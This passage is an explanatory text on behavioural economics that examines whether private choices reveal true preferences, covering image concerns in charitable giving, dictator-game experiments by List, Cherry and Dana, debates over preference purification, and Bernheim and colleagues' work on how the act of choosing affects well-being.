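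The researchers checked whether price lists change answers even when image is not involved by giving another 366 people a choice between money and a 35-euro voucher for the university's online shop. At a price of 10 euros, 25.3 per cent chose the voucher when asked directly and 29.8 per cent chose it on a list, but the difference was not significant. The result supports the image explanation, although this experiment took place online during the pandemic and the main one took place in a laboratory.

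On the price list, 26.4 per cent of people refused every offer in private, choosing the donation even over 200 euros, and 43.8 per cent did so in front of the committee. In the model, people who weigh lives against money may refuse every offer if they care enough about their image, including their self-image, so their choices can look the same as those of people who refuse on principle to give up a life for money.

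### Why the order reverses

The model predicts a reversal because a price list makes it harder to imitate generous people when image concerns are weak and easier when those concerns are strong. Both effects appear with the same high and low types as before, at a price of 122 euros. Suppose the computer draws a price uniformly between 0 and 200 euros.

When the image concern is weak (µ = 0.1), a high type who faces the direct question loses 2 euros by giving, because the donation is worth 120 to her. If nobody else gave, a gift would raise the estimate of her v from the average of 90 to 120. That increase is worth 3 euros to her, so she gives. Low types would lose far too much by imitating her, so 50 of the 100 people give.

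On the list, a high type can distinguish herself just by stating her true limit of 120 euros. A low type who claimed the same limit would face a 30 per cent chance of a price between 60 and 120 euros. That price would average 90 euros, 30 more than the donation is worth to her, so her expected loss would be 9 euros. The gain in image is worth only 6 euros, so she would not make the claim. High types therefore have no need to exaggerate, and nobody gives at 122 euros.

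Now let µ be 1.7. A low type who refuses every price up to 200 euros has a 70 per cent chance of drawing one above 60, which is their v. Prices above 60 average 130, or 70 more than v, so the expected loss is 49 euros. If everyone refuses every price, a low type who does the same raises the estimate of their v from 60 to 90, which is worth 51 euros to them. This exceeds the expected loss, so all 100 people choose the donation on the list. With the direct question, a low type who gives loses 62 euros for certain. This is more than the 51 euros they would gain if everyone gave, so not all low types give. In the stable outcome, about 32 of the 50 low types give, as do the other 50 people, for a total of 82 givers.

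Stating a high limit on the list only partly commits people to paying, because the computer may draw a price above it, in which case they pay nothing. When they do pay, they usually pay less than their limit.

The reversal doesn't occur for every population and price. With these two types, the list never produces more giving than the direct question at exactly 100 euros, the price in the experiment. The results therefore support the general mechanism, but they don't show how much self-image matters to each participant. The model predicts both methods would give the same answer if people had no image concern. So if the 10-point gap between the two private conditions is real and self-image caused it, at least one of the private figures must differ from what people would choose without that concern.

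### Habits formed in front of others

Ines might also give in private without thinking about anyone's opinion, even her own. Jillian Jordan and David Rand propose that people form habits because of reputation and then carry them into anonymous, one-time encounters. Someone who has learned that others usually find out what she does may act as though they will, without considering each time whether they can.

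*Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) discusses an evolutionary version of this idea, the mismatch hypothesis, according to which human social psychology evolved in small groups where people always dealt with relatives or long-term partners and nothing was truly anonymous. Generosity in a laboratory would then be a leftover from those conditions, like a fear of snakes in someone for whom cars are the greater danger.

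A habit of this kind can also make sense today, because wrongly thinking a choice is private can be worse than wrongly thinking it is public. Say Ines would lose goodwill worth 2,000 euros if others learned that she had kept 100 euros. If more than one in 20 of the choices she thinks are private become known, she does better on average by always giving up the 100 euros than by keeping it whenever she thinks she is alone. She would then sometimes give when she really was alone.

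Raihani and Bshary report evidence that people adjust to their circumstances, cooperating more when others can see their contributions and less when they know a relationship is about to end. Early humans probably also met strangers through trade and feuds, so anonymous dealings may not be as new as the mismatch hypothesis requires. But people might adjust to privacy only partly, so a fall in giving when the audience leaves doesn't show that the habit has stopped.

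Studies by Rand and others, which Raihani and Bshary cite, suggest that people use rules of thumb from daily life when deciding whether to cooperate but can quickly adapt them to the laboratory. These habits may therefore weaken as people experience real anonymity. If so, Ines's tenth private choice could be a better guide to her underlying preferences than her first.

Generosity towards anonymous strangers does not alone establish the habit account, because people who cared about others or about their self-image would also give. Some theorists instead explain this generosity by competition between groups, in which those whose members helped one another did better. Raihani and Bshary object that such competition would favour helping members of one's own group, and that laboratory participants have no particular reason to assume a stranger belongs to theirs.

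If Ines does give out of habit, neither a more private room nor setting µ to zero will remove the habit's influence, because the habit doesn't depend on what anyone will infer from her choice. A model with no separate term for habit would treat it as part of how much she values the donation. That may be right, since a child who learns to tell the truth after being caught lying can grow into an adult who sincerely values honesty.

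### Whether self-image belongs in the residue

The private-baseline rule counts Ines's gift as her preference if she gives alone because she can't bear to think of herself as stingy, but not if she gives in public because she can't bear for her colleagues to think she is. Anyone who uses the rule needs a reason to count concern for self-image but exclude concern for reputation.

One possible reason is that self-image is part of the person. Wanting to be able to live with oneself is close to what most people mean by having a conscience. If we removed this wish from Ines's choices, we might identify her real preference as something she would be ashamed to want. Her opinion of herself also matters to her wherever she is, whereas her colleagues' opinion matters mainly when they might hear what she did.

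This is a good reason not to dismiss self-image as a distortion. But Falk's experiment suggests that its influence can vary a lot from one private room to another. Self-image also depends on other people. Bénabou and Henkel point out that different groups teach people to value different qualities in themselves, such as courage in an army or intelligence in a university. They also quote Adam Smith's description of conscience as an "impartial spectator" within us, which makes even private moral judgement resemble being watched.

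If we discard social image because one person's gain is another's loss, the same reasoning applies to self-image. Bénabou and colleagues note that in their model the reputation givers gain exactly offsets what non-givers lose, so counting image can exaggerate how much a donation benefits society as a whole. Likewise, when self-image makes µ equal to 1, the 75 people who give rate themselves at 100 and the 25 who don't rate themselves at 60. The average is 90, the same as if nobody had learned anything about themselves. Everyone can gain only if some deceive themselves, for example by forgetting their selfish choices.

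Treating both kinds of image alike would be more consistent, but it creates a problem either way. If we count both as part of what Ines wants, her public choice is as good a guide to her preferences as her private one, and the comparison has nothing to remove. If we exclude both, we can't observe what remains in any private setting and have to calculate it from a model.

A more promising distinction is between wanting to be generous and wanting to seem generous. If Ines wants to be generous, she needs to know whether her money helps the patients, so she will turn the page and read about them. If she only wants to seem generous, even to herself, she may be happier not knowing. This distinction gives us a reason to keep one part of self-image and discard another. It also applies to social image, because Ines may want her colleagues' respect only if she deserves it. Removing the audience therefore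 would not separate the two motives. Offering free information would be a better test, although Ines might also not turn the page because she was tired.

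## Checking whether private choices are stable

The private-baseline rule treats what Ines does alone as a guide to what she prefers everywhere, including in front of others. This makes sense only if her private choice doesn't depend too much on the particular private setting. Researchers can test this by keeping visibility low and constant while they change something else. The Bonn donation experiment gives one reason for doubt. Under double-blind conditions, 59 per cent of people gave when asked directly, but 48 per cent gave when using a price list. Some dictator games have produced much larger changes.

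### Adding an option to take money

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied what dictators could do. Students at the University of Maryland sat in two rooms, with no contact between them. In the basic version, everyone received 5 dollars, and each dictator received another 5 dollars and could pass any part of the second 5 dollars to an anonymous partner. In other versions, dictators could also take up to 1 dollar or up to 5 dollars from their partner. In the last version, both students had earned their money.

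| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Letting students take a single dollar halved the share who gave anything. When they could take up to $5 of unearned money, half of them took at least $4.50. The economist Nicholas Bardsley had already found that dictators give less when they can also take, in a game where they could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

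These results are hard to explain if people give because they dislike inequality. If a dictator has 10 dollars, the partner has 5, and the dictator gives up a dollar to narrow the gap, that dictator has no reason to want a wider one. The new option should attract only people who would have given nothing, so the number of givers should stay the same.

If List's groups were alike, at least 36 of every 100 students would give something in the basic version but not when they could take a dollar. Some of them may prefer taking a dollar to every other option. But anyone who would give 1 dollar in the basic version and neither give nor take in the other would reverse a choice between two amounts that were available both times. The agreement rule would leave those amounts unranked, even though the audience had not changed.

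List's procedure hid the dictators from their partners, but probably not completely from the experimenters. List suspects that "with full anonymity and proper wording" nearly everyone would take the full 5 dollars. So the dictators may still have cared how they looked, and that depends on whether they had the option to take. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but when they can also take 5 dollars, leaving the partner's money alone shows some restraint. They can then seem decent, to an experimenter or to themselves, without giving anything away.

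A defender of the model-based rule could therefore accept List's results and attribute them to image. In the payoff formula, the image gain from giving would have fallen while visibility and v stayed the same. Someone who uses the private-baseline rule cannot make this defence and must conclude that most students prefer to give in one version and prefer not to in the next.

List's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that students infer from the options what is expected of them. An experimenter who hands someone 5 dollars and then asks whether they would like to share it seems to be hoping for a gift. Once taking is allowed, giving nothing seems acceptable. Being allowed to take may also lead dictators to think they have a claim to all the money. If people look for hints like these, removing the audience won't help much, because every private choice also comes with some.

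### Sharing earned money

In List's last version, students in both rooms first spent half an hour handling mail for a charity's fund-raising campaign. The dictators earned $10 and their partners $5. Of the 47 dictators, 31 then neither gave nor took money, 13 took some and 3 gave some.

An earlier experiment by the economist Todd Cherry also found that people share less of what they have earned. Dictators acted selfishly in 76 per cent of cases when they had earned the money, and in 26 per cent when the experimenter had given it to them.

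In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) combined earned money with a double-blind procedure, and 95 per cent of dictators gave nothing. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith had run a double-blind game with unearned money, in which people shared in about 40 per cent of cases. Because these were separate experiments, the source of the money may not explain the whole gap. According to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), 97 per cent of dictators kept everything when Cherry and colleagues also raised the stakes.

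Nobody could trace the dictators' choices in either experiment, but roughly two fifths of them gave money in one and one twentieth in the other. Any estimate of how many people privately prefer to share must therefore specify where the money came from. Ines did nothing to earn her 100 euros, so if she gives them away when alone, a financial adviser would be rash to conclude that she wants to donate 100 euros of her wages.

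### Relevant facts, wording and noise

Private choices in these experiments could be context-dependent and still reveal something stable. "Context-dependent" can describe a person who responds consistently to a relevant fact, one who can be swayed by irrelevant wording, or one who answers somewhat at random.

Who earned the money is relevant because many people think that those who work for money have a stronger claim to it. Someone with this view might share a windfall, keep their own wages and leave other people's wages alone, and most dictators in List's last version did leave both sets of earnings alone. Such a person's choices vary because the same principle has different implications in different cases. This variation doesn't count against the residue, but it means the residue is a rule for responding to facts rather than a single answer such as "gives" or "keeps".

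Concern for image could still explain part of the effect. List suggests that people disapprove more of taking earned money than of taking an experimenter's money. This explanation works less well for the double-blind experiment by Cherry and colleagues, where the only person who could disapprove of a particular dictator was that dictator.

List notes that giving in anonymous dictator games rises substantially when the instructions use less neutral words, and also when dictators learn something about the recipient. Information about the recipient may be a good reason to give more, but a change in wording that adds no information is not. If Ines gives when her form says "donate" and takes the cash when it says "transfer", we have not found a private preference between the cash and the patients' treatment.

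The option to take is harder to classify. List found that many students avoided the most selfish choice in every version, so perhaps they consistently followed the principle of not doing the worst thing they could. But that principle would make the partner's income depend on the worst thing the experimenter happened to allow, and few people would defend it if they heard it stated. It also looks a lot like a way to protect one's image.

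The simplest reason for private choices to vary is random error. Suppose each of 100 people has a fixed preference but picks the other option by mistake 10 per cent of the time. If they choose twice in the same private setting, on average 18 of them will choose differently the second time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). The agreement rule would leave the options unranked for all 18. After ten private choices, only about 35 people would have chosen the same option every time.

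A researcher can deal with noise of this kind by asking repeatedly and treating someone who gives nine times out of ten as a giver. The researcher can also compare how many people switch between two private choices with how many switch between a private and a public one. In this example, about nine people would switch in each direction between the private choices, so the totals would barely change. If 20 people switch when an audience arrives and all of them switch towards giving, noise is a poor explanation. Some of the inconsistency in people's ratings of AI outputs may also be noise.

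To learn whether a private choice lasts, a researcher has to go back to the same people months later. List's experiment can't show this because each student took part only once. Stable totals aren't enough either, because different people may have given each time. When both choices are private, participants can mark their forms with a secret code word, which lets the researcher match each person's answers without weakening double-blind privacy.

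### Preferences made when someone asks

Many psychologists doubt that people have existing preferences to uncover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are associated with the view that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a strong version, in which people don't combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgement until they need it, and the circumstances then affect which aspects get the most weight. They add that this may explain why people's predictions of their own choices are often wrong. If people could look up an existing preference, they should be able to report it accurately.

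A well-known experiment, described in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), shows how large these effects can be. Some students chose between receiving a coffee mug and receiving various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The usual explanation is that the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one. This explanation doesn't establish which price is right, or whether there is a right price.

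In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry, even though their hunger that day had nothing to do with how hungry they would be the following week.

An audience could affect Ines in a similar way. Alone with her form, she may think about what she could buy with 100 euros. In a room full of people, she may think more about the patients, because other people are on her mind. This effect is separate from any wish to impress the audience, so setting the image term to zero would not remove it. Being alone would also have influenced her, by drawing her attention to the money.

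People don't construct every preference on the spot, however. Hausman gives the example of a longtime vegetarian who is unlikely to order a steak, but whose ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might change with the company, the time of day or the menu's font. Someone who has supported hospitals for twenty years probably brings a preference to the experiment, while a student who has never thought about tuberculosis treatment may have to form one there. Laboratory tasks are often unfamiliar, so they may make private choices look less stable than they are in ordinary life.

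People may construct their preferences when asked, which also limits what a researcher can conclude from repeating the same test. If Ines gives the same answer in March and September, she may have a lasting preference, or the same room may have brought the same thoughts to mind. The second test would be more informative if the researcher changed the room, the wording and the time of day.

### The search for an inner rational agent

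Infante and colleagues use results like these to criticise what they call preference purification. Economists who purify preferences treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. This works only if error-free reasoning would give each person a ranking that settles the choice and doesn't depend on context. Infante and colleagues argue that these economists therefore treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

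They argue that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. Some psychologists distinguish between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. We have no particular reason to expect slow thinking to act as the rational agent and produce a complete set of preferences by itself, because it evolved later and seems mainly to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty.

Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, an imaginary person who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. If there is one correct way to weigh the pleasure of cake against the benefits of fruit, SuperReasoner will find it. But if reasoning can't settle the matter, he makes no error by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, depends on the display. Choices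 can therefore vary with context even when nobody has made a mistake.

We can give Ines the same powers. She knows what the treatment would do for each patient and everything she could do with 100 euros. If she concludes that the patients matter more, she will give wherever she is. But if her reasons don't determine an answer, she might feel inclined to give in the room and to keep the money when alone. She could follow both inclinations without contradicting anything she believes.

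The argument applies less directly to audiences than to cake displays, because Infante and colleagues are concerned with influences that seem irrelevant to a person's interests, and a good reputation is often useful. A defender of the private-baseline rule can say that Ines makes no mistake in public, but has an additional reason to give, which the private room removes. This reply works only if v in the payoff formula is the same number when she is alone, in the room, hungry or filling in a price list. Without evidence for this, assuming a fixed v is the same as assuming an inner rational agent.

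The objection is most serious for the model-based rule, which requires a fixed v, and least serious for the agreement rule, which leaves switchers' options unranked.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned three criticisms he found in the argument: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that we have little evidence about them, and that policies should help people choose instead of satisfying them. He also argued that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can reasonably infer that he prefers fruit. In other cases, experimenters could present the options without bias.

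Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe's regrets also depend on context. In front of the mirror, he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures and spontaneity also matter, and he might regret having brought too little money to buy cake. Asking Joe which setting best represents his true self would raise the same problem as asking Ines which of her choices should count.

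They also doubt that experimenters can find an unbiased way to ask. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when asked which they want, but put a higher price on the other when asked how much each is worth to them. This pattern, known as preference reversal, occurs even though both questions seem fair.

The same difficulties arise with Ines. She may later regret giving the money away in the public session, or regret keeping it in the private one. Her regret is evidence about her preferences, but we can't simply trust the regret she feels alone and dismiss the regret she feels among friends.

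She might still resolve the conflict by thinking about it. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who preferred a certain 500,000 dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000. The two preferences broke a rule of his own theory. Savage pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that the options in each pair differed only if one of the first 11 tickets was drawn. Considering just those tickets, he preferred the 500,000 dollars, so he changed his second answer and felt he had corrected an error.

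Infante and colleagues accept that he could reasonably settle the matter this way. But he did it by making a third choice and trusting it more than the other two, and he might have chosen differently if he had followed another line of thought. If Ines reflects and decides to give in both settings, we should probably respect her decision, but it doesn't follow that she preferred this all along.

By his 2022 essay, Hausman had moved closer to his critics and rejected purified preferences, except in cases of false belief. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks poisoned wine because she thinks it is ordinary wine, and we can say what she would have preferred if she had known. We could correct Ines's choice in the same way if she wrongly believed the charity was a fraud, but being watched does not give her such a false belief.

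Someone could also defend purification without assuming an inner agent or other hidden psychological process, by defining Ines's purified preferences as the ones she would have if we made her attitudes consistent with as few changes as possible. But we could make her consistent by changing either her public choice or her private one, and neither change is obviously smaller.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, which presents an impossibility result for purification, sorts methods by the principle they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some methods require that what is good for a person should not depend on context, while others give authority to the person's own choices. These principles conflict for a switcher like Ines, which is part of the problem. If we follow each of her choices, our judgement of what is good for her will change with the audience, so to reach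 a single judgement we have to overrule one of the choices.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming that it is the true one. Likewise, someone who manages Ines's money and needs a single answer could adopt her private choice as a convention, but would have to defend it on practical or moral grounds, not as a discovery about her. Infante and colleagues also point out that people who know their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices. Ines might want her money to go to the patients when she says so in public and to stay in her account when she says so in private.

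### Evidence that would support stability

None of this rules out stable private choices, and the vegetarian's refusal of steak is probably one. The following results would support calling Ines's private choice stable:

- She makes the same choice months later under equally strong privacy, apart from occasional slips.
- Her choice stays the same when the researcher rewords the form, changes the elicitation method or asks at another time of day.
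- Adding an option that she doesn't take, such as an option to take money from someone else, leaves her choice among the original options unchanged.
- When a relevant fact changes, such as who earned the money, her choice changes in a direction that the researcher predicted from her earlier choices.
- She switches more often between private and public settings than between one private setting and another.

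## Preferring to choose something and preferring to be given it

Suppose Ines passes all of these tests, and reliably gives the 100 euros to the charity when she is alone. This doesn't show that she would want someone who manages her money to send 100 euros to the charity for her, because in every test she was the one deciding. If she gives because she couldn't bear to be the person who took the cash, she might be relieved if somebody else decided to leave her with the money.

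### Norma and her friend

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, describe a person who shares with others whenever she can. Having the option to share may make her happy, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the option. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call the guilty sharer Norma. She must divide money with a friend and always splits it equally, because she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish at heart, and badly wants someone else to make the decision and give her everything.

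A private room doesn't solve this problem. Norma may be protecting her self-image or may dislike being responsible, but in both cases she feels guilty because the choice is hers.

Kőszegi and Rabin write down preferences of this kind with a formula, which in simplified form is

well-being = f(outcome) − θ × (best available g − g(outcome))

Here f measures how much the person likes an outcome, g measures how well it meets a standard she feels bound by, and θ is how much it bothers her to fall short of the best she could have done. Suppose Norma has 10 euros to divide. Let f be the number of euros she gets, let g fall by one for every euro by which the two shares differ, and let θ be 0.8. If she keeps everything, she gets 10 euros but loses 8 in guilt, because she could have split the money equally. If someone else gives her everything and she couldn't have prevented it, she feels no guilt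 and enjoys the full 10.

Now compare her with Berta, who dislikes having more than her friend no matter who decided it.

| Situation | Norma's well-being | Berta's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Could split or keep everything, and splits | 5 | 5 |
| Could split or keep everything, and keeps everything | 2 | 2 |
| Someone else gives her half | 5 | 5 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 2 |

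Both women split the money whenever the decision is theirs, so we can't tell them apart by watching them choose. But a third party who gave all the money to Norma would double her well-being compared with an equal split, and one who gave it all to Berta would cut hers by more than half.

### The non-comparability problem

Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. When Ines chooses, she gets an outcome together with the experience of having chosen it, but when a planner chooses for her, she gets the outcome without that experience. The planner needs to know how she ranks outcomes chosen for her, but her choices show how she ranks outcomes she chooses herself.

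They write a person's well-being as U(X, x), where X is the set of options and x is the one she picks. From any set X, she picks the x that makes U(X, x) largest. Adding a term W(X) that depends only on the set raises or lowers every option in it by the same amount, so someone with well-being U(X, x) + W(X) makes exactly the same choices. Berta's numbers are Norma's plus a W of −8 when the only option is that she gets everything, and 0 for the other sets. Since W can be anything, the choices a person makes within each set don't show which set she would be better off facing.

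Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that any pattern of choices is compatible with any situation being the one that makes a person happiest. In their most extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if the death were unavoidable. Common sense rules this out, and they don't think economists should worry about it. Economists usually assume that well-being depends on what people get and not on what else they could have had. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this assumption good enough for many purposes, but data on choices can't confirm it.

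Kőszegi and Rabin are more worried about decisions that affect other people. In experiments, most participants would rather get 11 dollars while a stranger gets 25 than have both get 10. They may still strongly dislike ending up behind, but choose the 11 dollars because they would feel even worse about costing the stranger 15. In a survey that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other side got more, even when their own share stayed the same.

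### Choosing who decides

A planner can't find out whether Norma would prefer to be given all the money by asking whether she wants to divide it herself or leave it to a third party who will certainly give her everything. If she picks the third party, she has still chosen to have everything when she could have shared. She would feel just as guilty, so she keeps the decision and splits the money. A planner who relied on her answer would wrongly conclude that taking away her option to share would make her worse off.

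Bernheim and colleagues prove that asking about more distant choices doesn't help either. In their model, a person values the outcome itself and also has a feeling about each choice that led to it, such as choosing from a menu, choosing the menu, or choosing which menus to consider. A step with only one possibility produces no feeling. They show that whatever values we assign to the outcomes themselves, some set of feelings fits all the person's choices, including those among menus.

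In the proof, whatever we subtract from the value of an outcome, we can add back to the feeling at some step where the person had a choice. For example, we can explain Norma's refusal to delegate by saying that having everything is worth 10 to her and that guilt about delegating takes away 8. We can also explain it by saying that having everything is worth only 2 to her and that she feels no guilt about delegating. The total is 2 under both explanations, less than the 5 she gets by splitting, so both predict that she will refuse.

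The two accounts disagree only when someone gives her the outcome and she has no choice at any step, because then there is no feeling to make up the difference. That is the case that matters to anyone who wants to decide for her, but her choices can never include it.

We could get an answer by assuming that only the last step affects how people feel, so that Norma would feel no guilt about choosing a delegate. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this. If choosing a dish affects how a diner feels, choosing the restaurant probably does too. We also can't test the assumption with the choices it is meant to interpret. Perhaps guilt fades when a choice is many steps away from the outcome, but if it fades because people lose track of where the steps lead, their answers won't be much use.

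### Paying to avoid the question

Several experiments have let people pay to avoid being asked to share. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006), 61 student dictators first decided how to divide 10 dollars with an anonymous receiver, who would then learn about the game. Before the receiver heard anything, the researchers offered each dictator 9 dollars to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never know about the game. Twenty of the 61 accepted, although they could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars. Seventeen of those 20 had been planning to give something.

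Another 24 dictators played a version in which the receiver would never know where any money came from, and only one of them paid to leave. So the dictators in the ordinary game were probably avoiding the receiver's expectations rather than the decision itself. Dana and colleagues compare this with the ring of Gyges. A disappointed receiver can still blame "someone" when the dictator is anonymous, but after a quiet exit the receiver doesn't know that anyone did anything.

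Lazear, Malmendier and Weber used a similar design in 2012 and concluded that people often share to avoid looking selfish. Bernheim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. When leaving paid at least as much as the most selfish choice in the game, well over half of participants left. Many also left when they could have earned more by staying and choosing selfishly.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested the idea in door-to-door charity collections. Before some visits, they left a flyer on the doorknob with the exact time of the visit, so households could choose whether to be home. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25 per cent. When it included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30 per cent, mostly because of fewer gifts under 10 dollars, according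 to the working-paper version.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated from this and a second field experiment that saying no to a collector for an in-state charity costs a person the equivalent of $3.80, and that the campaigns on average left households worse off. They suggested letting households opt out, as an alternative to a do-not-solicit list.

These experiments are good evidence that some people who give would rather not be asked. Using them to put a price on being asked is more difficult. If someone will leave a sharing game for 4 dollars but not for less, researchers usually infer that playing it is worth 4 dollars to them. This inference relies on what Bernheim and colleagues call the comparability hypothesis, which holds that a person leaves for a given sum if and only if they would rather be assigned that sum than be assigned the game. The hypothesis fails if leaving makes people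 feel guilty, or if having the option to leave changes how it feels to stay. The prices that YMCA members put on public recognition depend on a similar assumption, since a member might agree to be listed because they feel a duty to, and still wish that the scheme didn't exist.

In 2025, Bernheim and colleagues asked 496 people to imagine a collector for a children's hospital coming to their door. In one scenario, they knew who was there and could decide not to answer. In another, they were out and saw the visit on a doorbell camera. The collector gets nothing whether people ignore the door or are out, but they expected to differ between the two on six of the seven feelings in the survey. Those whose answers showed some inclination to give expected to feel more guilt if they ignored the door than if they were out, by over 30 per cent of the length of the scale.

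A ban on door-to-door collections would be more like being out when the collector calls, while an opt-out box is more like ignoring the door. The amount people would pay to avoid a collector therefore doesn't reliably measure how much they would value a ban. But people in this survey only imagined their feelings, and they may be wrong about how guilty they would feel.

### An experiment with assigned splits

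To measure how much it matters who decides, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2021 and analysed 2,740 participants, most of whom fall in the main sample of 2,365. Each had a randomly chosen partner and faced two or three kinds of situation:

- In an assigned split, a computer set both payments. Most participants saw only the result, without any alternatives. The partner would learn that the participant was not responsible.
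- In a dictator game, the participant chose between a fairer split and a less equal one, such as 2 dollars each or 4 dollars and nothing. The partner would learn what the options were and which one the participant chose.
- In an opt-out game, which about half the participants saw, they could play a dictator game or take between 3 and 5 dollars and leave. If they left, the partner would not know that there had been a decision.

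After each decision or assignment, participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction it gave them, or would give them later. They also rated the options they hadn't chosen.

Bernheim and colleagues then used the dictator games to estimate how much weight each feeling had in people's choices. With the other ratings held constant, raising an option's guilt rating from the bottom of the scale to the top made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose it. The same increase in financial satisfaction made them 28 points more likely to choose it. The researchers applied these weights to the ratings of the assigned splits to estimate how good an outcome is for someone who didn't choose it. They converted the estimates into dollars by comparing them with the ratings people gave when the computer assigned them money and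 their partners nothing.

In the game where a player chose between $2 for each player and $4 for themselves, choosing the $4 was worth only as much as being assigned $2.31. Choosing the equal split was worth $4.34, more than the $4 the two players received in total.

Participants were better off when the computer decided, whichever split they got. Being assigned the less equal split was worth $1.03 more to them than choosing it, and being assigned the more equal split was worth $0.37 more. Choosing the more equal split left them worse off on balance, even though they felt prouder than when it was assigned.

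Because choosing hurts more when the choice is selfish, people's choices exaggerate how much they gain from fairness. When Bernheim and colleagues compared everyone's ratings of both options, the gain from the fairer split was $0.80 larger in the dictator games than when the computer decided. The $1.03 and $0.37 differ by less than this because they count only the options people chose. A planner who relied on the dictator games would overestimate the share of people better off with the fairer split by between 7 and a little over 15 per cent, depending on the game.

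The average participant was still not much like Norma. In the game above, choosing the equal split was worth about 2 dollars more than choosing the selfish one. After subtracting the average exaggeration of $0.80, being assigned the equal split is still worth over a dollar more than being assigned the 4 dollars. Most of the apparent preference for fairness in that game therefore remains when someone else decides. The subtraction changes which option people prefer only if they were close to indifferent.

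Some participants also saw which alternative the computer had not selected. This made the more equal split $0.38 less attractive, perhaps because people could see the money they had missed. Being assigned that split was then no longer clearly better than choosing it, but being assigned the less equal split was still worth $0.76 more than choosing it.

The opt-out games confirmed both reasons for doubting the comparability hypothesis. Participants felt worse about leaving with a sum than about being assigned the same sum, though they would have paid $1.15 to leave with it instead of staying and openly keeping it. Having the option to leave also reduced the value of choosing the fairer split by $0.42 for those who stayed. These effects push the price inferred from people's willingness to leave in opposite directions, and in one of three games they roughly cancelled out. In the other two, the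 inferred price was about 90 cents too low. When the choice was between $2 each and $4 for oneself, willingness to leave implied that playing was worth $4.11, whereas the ratings implied $5.01.

Partners in the experiment learned what dictators chose, and learned that participants were not responsible for the assigned splits. Some of the $1.03 may therefore reflect discomfort at what an anonymous partner would think, and the experiment can't separate this from the guilt Norma would feel if nobody ever knew. Only one of the 24 dictators in Dana and colleagues' secret version exited, which suggests that the partner's knowledge matters a lot. Isolating private guilt would require comparing chosen and assigned splits when the partner never learns that there was anything to decide.

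### What the remedy assumes

Kőszegi and Rabin recommend combining data on choices with other evidence, such as how happy people say they are. Bernheim and colleagues object to relying on a single question about this. Suppose Norman rates his hunger 3 and his tiredness 6, where higher numbers are better. If he rates his happiness 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness. If he rates his satisfaction 5, he has done the reverse. How well off we judge him to be then depends on whether we ask about "happiness" or "satisfaction", and we can't tell from anything about Norman which word is right. In the experiment, guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction all helped to predict what people chose, even after the researchers accounted for happiness and satisfaction.

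Letting people's own choices set the weights is a clear improvement, but the method still depends on self-reports. These reports don't have to be accurate, but each rating must relate to what people feel in the same way in every situation. Bernheim and colleagues checked several ways this could fail. Asking about feelings before the choice rather than after made no difference, and weights estimated from the opt-out games predicted choices in the dictator games well. But people make choices in both games. When the computer assigns a split, there is no choice to compare with the prediction, so the weights are hardest to test in the situation where a planner would use them.

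The method also assumes that only mental states matter to a person's welfare. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious and mention the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experience they wanted. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

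Ines might have a similar objection. If she never hears about the charity, she won't feel guilty about the patients, and her ratings might be excellent. By this measure, a planner could make her better off by hiding the charity from her and giving her the cash. If she wants the patients to live, the planner has failed her, whether or not she finds out. Her private gift would have been a better guide to her wishes than her feelings about an assigned 100 euros.

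### Acting for someone else

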